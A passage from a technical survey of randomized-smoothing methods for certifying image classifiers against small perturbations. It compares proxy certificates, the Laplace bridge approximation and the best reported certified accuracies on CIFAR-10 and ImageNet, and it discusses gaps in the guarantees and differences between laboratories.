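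At σ = 0.5, the highest false approval rate allowed is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The method adds one false approval to its count as a precaution, so with 500 calibration images the measured rate is at least 1/501, or about 0.2%. This is above the limit for r = 0.75, so no threshold qualifies and the basic method certifies nothing at that radius. A version that takes 20,000 noisy samples per calibration image can certify images there.

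The table compares the certified accuracy, in per cent, of the proxy and ordinary smoothing on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. Ordinary smoothing uses 2,000 noisy copies in the ResNet-50 rows and 10,000 in the row with a diffusion denoiser and BEiT.

| Classifier and radius | Ordinary smoothing | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, r = 0.14 | 56.1 | 48.5 |
| ResNet-50, r = 0.5 | 47.6 | 28.0 |
| Denoiser and BEiT, r = 0.5 | 51.6 | 34.0 |

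The certificate takes one call, but the label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so each image needs 51 calls. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tried using the proxy as a filter, running the full certificate only on images the proxy rejected. With the ResNet-50 at r = 0.14, this took an average of 829 calls instead of 2,000, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, including those the proxy rejects. At r = 0.5 the proxy approved 29% of images with the ResNet-50, so up to one approval in six could be false without violating the guarantee. The measured rate was much lower, 0.26% of all images. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large data sets or deciding which inputs deserve the full certificate.

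### The Laplace bridge

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the network calls with a formula. The method runs the network once on the clean image and computes how the network's internal features respond to small changes in the pixels. It then treats the network as linear around the image, so that Gaussian noise on the pixels becomes Gaussian noise on the class scores. A known approximation, the Laplace bridge, converts the distribution of scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. The method draws 100,000 of these lists, counts how often class A has the highest probability, computes the Clopper–Pearson bound from that count and puts it into the usual radius formula.

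With this method, certifying an ImageNet image took 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5, and certifying a CIFAR-10 image with a small network on a Raspberry Pi 4 took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

Lin and colleagues present the radius as a guarantee for each input, but their argument is incomplete because the Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the error from drawing a finite number of lists, not the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the network's real votes. They prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the Gaussian one when the scores vary little, but the radius is not reduced to account for the remaining error, and the theorem does not bound the error of treating the network as linear.

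The error from a linear approximation can be large. In Głuch and Urbanke's two-disc example, the classifier's answer is constant around the centre of the left disc, so a linear approximation there predicts the same label for every noisy copy at any σ. At σ = 1, only 39% of the copies actually get that label.

The results of Lin and colleagues support the same conclusion. For a ResNet-110 trained without noise, at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, ordinary sampling certified 8.4% of images at r = 0, and the Laplace bridge certified 85.4%. Both procedures estimate the same vote share, but only ordinary sampling measures it directly, so for most of these images the bridge certifies a majority that does not exist. Its radii guarantee nothing about the smoothed classifier, for individual inputs or on average.

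### The highest certified accuracies as of 2026

None of the methods with varying noise or fewer samples improved on the best fixed-σ results at small and medium radii. The table gives the highest ℓ2 certified accuracies, in per cent, among the methods compared so far. All of them were obtained by ordinary sampling, with a guarantee for each image.

| Data and radius | Certified accuracy | Method | Conditions |
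|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 70.7 | APNDC | 512 images, about 10⁸ network calls each |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 46.6 | One-step denoising, ResNet-110 fine-tuned on harmful noise | 500 images |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 32.0 | DiffSmooth | 500 images, best of nine noise settings |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 77.8 | DensePure | Up to 400 denoiser calls per noisy copy |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 67.0 | DensePure | The same |
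| ImageNet, 2.0 | 42.2 | DensePure | The same |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 29 | One-step denoising, BEiT-v2 fine-tuned on harmful noise | 100 images |

At radius 1.5 on ImageNet, the BEiT-v2 fine-tuned on harmful noise reaches 56% certified accuracy and DensePure reaches 54.6%. The first figure was measured on only 100 images, so the gap is too small to rank one above the other.

Each row uses the best noise level for its radius, so the rows do not describe a single classifier that a defender could deploy. Jeong and Shin call such comparisons misleading for this reason.

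Differences between laboratories are also as large as most of the claimed improvements. Four groups measured the certified accuracy of one-step denoising on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5 with 10,000 noisy copies. Carlini and colleagues found 67.8%, Sun and colleagues 64.4%, Jeong and Shin 52.2%, and Zargarbashi and colleagues 51.6%. Jeong and Shin used a smaller classifier, but the other three used a large BEiT after a diffusion model. A new method that beats its own baseline by five points may still score below another group's baseline.

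The comparison table of Lin and colleagues lists a higher figure, 78.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, for a sampling method called UCAN. UCAN uses noise whose strength differs between pixels, which certifies an ellipsoid around the image. The ℓ2 radius reported in the other results corresponds to the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis, so the UCAN figure is comparable only if its radius of 0.5 is that length.

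Networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant can be certified without sampling. Zargarbashi and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14 for the largest of them, LipNeXt-2B. This guarantee holds for every input with no statistical error and takes a single pass. Smoothing certifies more images at more than three times that radius, but it needs thousands of passes.
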